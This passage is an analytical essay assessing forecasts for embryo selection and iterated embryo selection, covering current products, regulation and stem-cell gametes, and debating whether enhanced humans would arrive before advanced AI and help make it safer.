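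Competition would spread embryo selection only if the advantage were visible. Nobody can see a gain of 1 or 2 IQ points in a single child, and even 6 would be hard to notice among children whose parents are mostly rich and educated. A government would wait more than twenty years for its first selected workers, with little to show voters in the meantime. The argument from competition is much stronger for IES, because the children would be obviously different. IES could also have a low cost per child, since a laboratory could run the procedure once and make large numbers of embryos from the resulting cell lines. But the weaker genetic tie between parents and child would still limit demand.

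An essay in Quartz, written when IVF had produced nearly six million babies, made the bolder forecast that within 20 years embryo selection would replace sex as the way "large numbers of us" conceive. Neither the polls nor clinic capacity supports this forecast.

### The forecast dates

The book adds up three delays and concludes that genetic enhancement is unlikely to have a significant impact on society before the middle of the century. Counting from 2014:

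| Step | Time allowed | Implied date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather enough data for effective selection | 5 to 10 years | 2019 to 2024 | Reached by about 2025 |
| Build significant uptake | 10 years | 2029 to 2034 | Early sales |
| Wait for the children to become productive | 20 to 25 years | 2049 to 2059 | Not begun on any scale |

Bostrom did not define "effective", but he wrote in his notes that a score explaining 12.5 per cent of the variance would give half of the maximum gains, which can serve as a test. The best study in 2013 reported 2.5 per cent, and Herasight's score reached about 12.5 per cent between siblings in 2025. So the first forecast was about right, perhaps a year too early. Bostrom also correctly predicted that simple selection could largely avoid the long safety trials that new treatments need, since it uses ordinary IVF and only changes which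 embryo is transferred first.

If the ten years of uptake began in 2025, the selected generation would become productive between 2055 and 2060. That is still within the fifty years Shulman and Bostrom considered, which end in 2064, so their prediction of "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects can't be tested for a long time.

### What is on sale, and where

Herasight and Nucleus Genomics both sell predictions of intelligence. Nucleus also screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts height, body mass index and eye colour, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). In 2025 Nucleus charged about $6,000 and Herasight up to $50,000, on top of the cost of IVF.

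In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that Nucleus's model projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) presented the figure in much the same way. If this is the gap between the lowest and highest embryos, the gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points. This agrees with Herasight's estimate after correction for test noise, and it assumes ten usable embryos.

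There is no good public count of customers. About one in ten American IVF births would have to involve selection for intelligence to reach even the 0.25 per cent in the first row of the grid, and actual use is probably well below that. Doctors are not encouraging the practice. In *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, Porneso (2026) writes that professional organisations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided.

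The United States leaves the decision to parents. Meyer and colleagues asked only that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, make companies describe the expected gains properly, and left open whether further rules are needed. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, so they may not test for intelligence. By late 2025, however, some patients in Britain were obtaining their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company to have the embryos ranked. Germany allows embryo testing only in narrow medical cases, much as Bostrom expected. As of late 2025, neither China nor Singapore had announced a programme to promote selection for intelligence.

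### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

The two right-hand columns of the grid depend on stem cell-derived gametes, for which early forecasts were less accurate. In 2008 the Hinxton Group, an international consortium on stem cell ethics, predicted human gametes from stem cells within ten years. Bostrom called progress up to 2014 "broadly consistent" with that prediction, but no one had made them by the end of 2018. He also quoted the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi, who thought in 2013 that human use might be 10 or even 50 years away. In 2025 Hayashi estimated that viable human eggs and sperm were about seven years away.

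Researchers have bred healthy mice from such cells, but human cells are harder to bring to maturity. In 2025 a team in Oregon tried a different method, putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and inducing the eggs to discard half the skin cells' chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the 82 eggs they made and fertilised reached the stage at which clinics normally transfer embryos, and these embryos had chromosomal abnormalities. Each attempt also used up a donated egg, so even a perfected version would not supply the hundred embryos per couple assumed in the 19-point column.

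Bostrom allowed at least a decade between a laboratory success and clinical use. If Hayashi is right about 2032, the first children from stem cell-derived eggs would then be born in the early 2040s and reach adulthood in the 2060s. Ten rounds of IES would add about five more years.

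## Would enhanced people arrive before advanced AI, and would they make it safer?

People enhanced enough to matter would probably arrive too late to work on the first advanced AI, unless AI progress stalls or governments hold it back for decades. If they did arrive in time, they might solve safety problems that no one has solved so far, or they might only help to build dangerous systems sooner.

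### From embryos to AI

MIRI expected that someone would eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. It worried that this would happen before anyone had solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. When it announced the paper in 2013, MIRI wrote that IES might be the only way of amplifying human intelligence, other than whole brain emulation, that could substantially change the odds if AGI came this century. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software.

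MIRI could not say whether enhancement would make a good outcome from AI more or less likely. A smarter humanity might be wiser and more likely to get AI right. But building AGI of any kind is easier to divide among many people than building a safe one, so extra talent might speed up unsafe AGI more than safe AGI.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that biotechnology could produce at least weak forms of superintelligence, for instance through a large population of people conceived by iterated embryo selection (IES). He expected machines to go much further. Transistors in 2014 already operated ten million times faster than neurons. Biological enhancement also cannot produce a sudden leap, because each generation has to grow up first.

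He also saw that enhanced people would speed up AI research. He asked readers to imagine the field in a world where the average person is the intellectual equal of Alan Turing or John von Neumann. Even if AGI proved too hard for people today, their enhanced descendants might be able to build it.

### Which would come first?

A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born in 2027, turn twenty in 2047, and could hardly be an established researcher before the 2050s. That child would also have gained only a few IQ points. The much larger gains require iterated embryo selection (IES), which depends on making eggs and sperm from stem cells. On the current outlook for that technology, the first people conceived through IES would reach adulthood in the late 2060s.

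A crash programme might be faster. The best-known advocate of one is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at MIRI. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that he was not smart enough to make advanced AI safe, and that probably nobody is. A participant in the discussion under his essay on human intelligence amplification, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make large genetic gains technically possible within five to ten years. The first people with those gains would then reach adulthood in the 2050s.

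AGI may well come sooner than that. Another participant in the same discussion expected it in 5 to 20 years, with superintelligence 1 to 10 years later. Those dates were later than the ones Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, were discussing. The participant guessed that large genetic gains would take about 50 years, partly because a lightly modified generation would have to grow up without serious problems before anyone tried larger changes.

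The participant described the 50 years as little more than a wild guess. But if AGI arrives within 20 years, a child selected today will not yet be twenty, and even a successful crash programme would be too late. The participant thought one enhanced generation could reach young adulthood before superintelligence only if both steps in AI took the longest time in their ranges.

### Is it too late to bother?

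Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he writes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. (He uses AGI narrowly, to mean a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after being created.) He still thinks enhancement deserves far more money and talent than it gets.

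His first reason is that nobody should be more than about 80 per cent confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He thinks current models are good mainly at tasks where they have many human examples to copy, so their rapid progress is weak evidence that they can form new concepts. He also expects AI to help little with the most important kinds of AI research, because coding was never what limited that research.

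A commenter on the *FAQ* expected more from current methods, because developers also train models on automatically graded tasks, which can teach models skills that the people who wrote the tasks may not have had. In the commenter's view, models still can't write such tasks for themselves when they meet a gap in their knowledge. The commenter expected models of about 2031 to be capable of learning to do this, though progress might then stay slow for years because each step would require building a new model. If that is right, copying human examples is less of a limit than Benson-Tilsen thinks, but slow progress would also leave more time for his plan. It is still reasonable to give some probability to AGI taking decades, but it would be hard to justify making that the main expectation.

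His second reason is that a ban on AI development could provide time, but someone would still have to use it to find a lasting solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, hopes that very intelligent people would use the time to solve alignment, according to Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call enhancement the most promising strategy to follow a shutdown of AI development, but they urge humanity to invest in several others too.

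Not everyone who works on enhancement considers it the top priority. In the LessWrong thread *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, someone who works on gene editing thought that alignment would most likely be solved by smart people working on it now, but also that it would be unfortunate to get a pause and have no plan for using it.

A pause in AI development would overcome the timing objection only if it lasted until the first people conceived by IES were adults, which would take about forty years, or 25 to 30 with a successful crash programme. No government has agreed to a pause of any length.

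Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to do it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without that much money, he doubts it would be quicker. Geneticists can learn from people already alive, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts to make adults more intelligent, and each experiment would take months or years. Animals are a poor substitute because no good measure of their intelligence carries over to people. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's and hard to reach with drugs or electrodes. Bostrom took a similar view in 2014, writing that changes to an embryo can shape the brain as it develops, while treatments for adults can only adjust an existing structure.

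This comparison is too favorable to embryo enhancement. Benson-Tilsen argues that genetic enhancement probably doesn't need testing from start to finish, because natural variation already provides the evidence. That is reasonable for gains within the normal range. For larger gains, a critic in the comments on the *FAQ* warned against assuming that the effects of genetic variants still add together, and waiting for even one test generation would add about twenty years.

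### What ten years would be worth

Benson-Tilsen also argues that hurrying is worthwhile even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose that enhancement will rescue the world in 50 years, and that more funding would bring this forward to year 40. The extra speed helps in the cases where AGI would otherwise have arrived between those two dates. If AGI has the same chance h of arriving in each year, the probability of such a case is:

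risk averted = (1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

He gives the results for 5 and 10 per cent a year. The same formula supplies the other two rows:

| Yearly chance of AGI | AGI more likely than not within | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Risk averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 45% | 8.2 percentage points |
| 5% | 14 years | 13% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| 30% | 2 years | less than 1 in a million | less than 1 in a million |

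If AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving each year, changes that begin in year 40 can do almost nothing to reduce the risk, because AGI will almost always have arrived long before. Year 40 would be 2066, about when the first people conceived by IES might reach adulthood.

The calculation assumes that AGI is always catastrophic if it comes first and that the rescue always works. If AGI were catastrophic only half the time and the rescue worked only half the time, the 5.2 points would shrink to 1.3.

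It also assumes that the yearly chance is constant and known, but uncertainty about it helps Benson-Tilsen's case. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that the figure is 30 per cent, and otherwise thinks it is 2 per cent, should expect the ten years to avert 1.6 points of risk, nearly all of it from the 2 per cent case. So the argument requires only that a long wait for AGI be reasonably possible, even if it is unlikely.

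Enhancement is a poor substitute for a pause, but it is worth pursuing during one because a pause makes it more valuable. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, bringing the rescue forward from year 50 to year 40 reduces the total risk by 1 percentage point. If a pause removed all the risk for twenty of the first 40 years, the same ten-year gain would reduce it by 7.9 points, because the world would be much more likely to last until the rescue.

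Percentage points alone don't settle where the money should go. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that creating smarter people who might then solve alignment is a very indirect strategy, and preferred to work on alignment directly and let a safe AI develop human enhancement afterwards. Benson-Tilsen's answer in the *FAQ* is that alignment is too hard to solve quickly, and that one more person makes a bigger difference in a neglected field. He asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up enhancement. That is a good reason for a few people to switch, but a much weaker one for moving a large share of the safety budget, because each additional person makes less difference as the field grows.

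### Would they make AI safer?

If enhancement sped up everything equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. In his book, Bostrom therefore asks whether it would speed up alignment more than AI development. He thinks it would, because AI developers can learn by trial and error, but nobody can practise on an AI that is rapidly improving itself. Alignment would thus depend more on foresight and theory, where extra time is a poor substitute for exceptional ability. He also expects more capable societies to recognise the danger sooner. He tentatively concludes that enhancement is desirable as far as the risk from AI is concerned.

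He accepted that the answer would differ for a problem that people can only solve through experience. For example, if a new weapon made every future war a threat to humanity, countries would need time to learn to live in peace, and faster invention would leave them less time.

Alignment research has become more experimental since 2014. Researchers can now test working models for deception and other faults, so they have some of the experience that Bostrom thought they would lack. If such tests are enough, his case for enhancement is weaker, but Benson-Tilsen doesn't think they are. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he writes that most of the important problems show up only in actual AGI, so experiments on earlier systems reveal little about them. Much of the case for enhancement depends on this claim about AI.

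In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen starts from the "reversal test", an argument Bostrom helped develop. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it should probably help. He admits this isn't a proof. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them.

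His argument from ideas is better. An AI that causes havoc is much easier to build than one that reliably does good, and a fatal first mistake leaves no chance to learn from it, so extra intelligence should help more with the harder task. He adds that a world with millions of geniuses already curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AGI. AI developers might also find it harder to dismiss warnings from people obviously more capable than themselves.

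He then wrote the sequel to make the strongest opposite case he could, though he doesn't believe all of it. It argues that researchers in AI development can try many ideas at once, see quickly which ones work and combine them. In alignment, progress often means learning why a whole class of solutions fails, and each new researcher has to absorb those lessons before being of much use. More talent would therefore help AI development more than alignment, and AI development also pays better. Most lawmakers would be older people born too early to be enhanced, so regulation might fall behind.

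Benson-Tilsen suggests in the essay that alignment benefits mainly from having more people who are extremely intelligent, while AI development also benefits from having more who are only somewhat intelligent. He has in mind gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, far more than one round of embryo selection could produce. If he is right, the two technologies in Shulman and Bostrom's paper could have opposite effects, with ordinary embryo selection mostly advancing AI development and IES helping alignment.

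The contrast would be less sharp if ordinary embryo selection became very common, because even a small gain for everyone would add many people at the very top of the intelligence range. But it is nowhere near that common, and the first people it adds there are likely to do the same kinds of work that most talented people in computing already do.

Higher intelligence may also do little to improve judgement. A commenter with a supposed IQ of 145 estimated that about 11 million people score higher, and noted that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Others in the thread thought the true number was well below that, but the argument also holds for one million. In what appears to be his reply, Benson-Tilsen calls this his most important open question. The observation counts against the hope that people who are clever enough would see the danger for themselves, though it isn't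 conclusive, because intelligent people may have weighed the risk and judged it small, or may have other work they care about.

Enhanced people might also have bad aims. The critic who preferred direct work on alignment feared that "unaligned" superintelligent humans could be even more dangerous than AI, since emotion and tribal loyalty also drive people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI can sound human and still be very different underneath. But they are talking about modestly smarter people, and it is less clear that their argument applies to someone with a gain of 100 IQ points, whose mind would be outside all human experience.

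Enhancement could do harm before any enhanced child grew up. Another commenter on *New cause area* argued that groups who see others as genetically inferior have often discriminated against them and committed atrocities, and that the people who develop a technology don't decide how society uses it. Partly for this reason, Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap and open to everyone. He also expects enhanced children to be too varied to form a distinct group. But he lists political conflict as one way enhancement could increase the risk from AI, because governments caught up in that conflict may have little attention left for an agreement on AI. The conflict could begin as soon as IES looked feasible, at least twenty years before the first enhanced adults could help.
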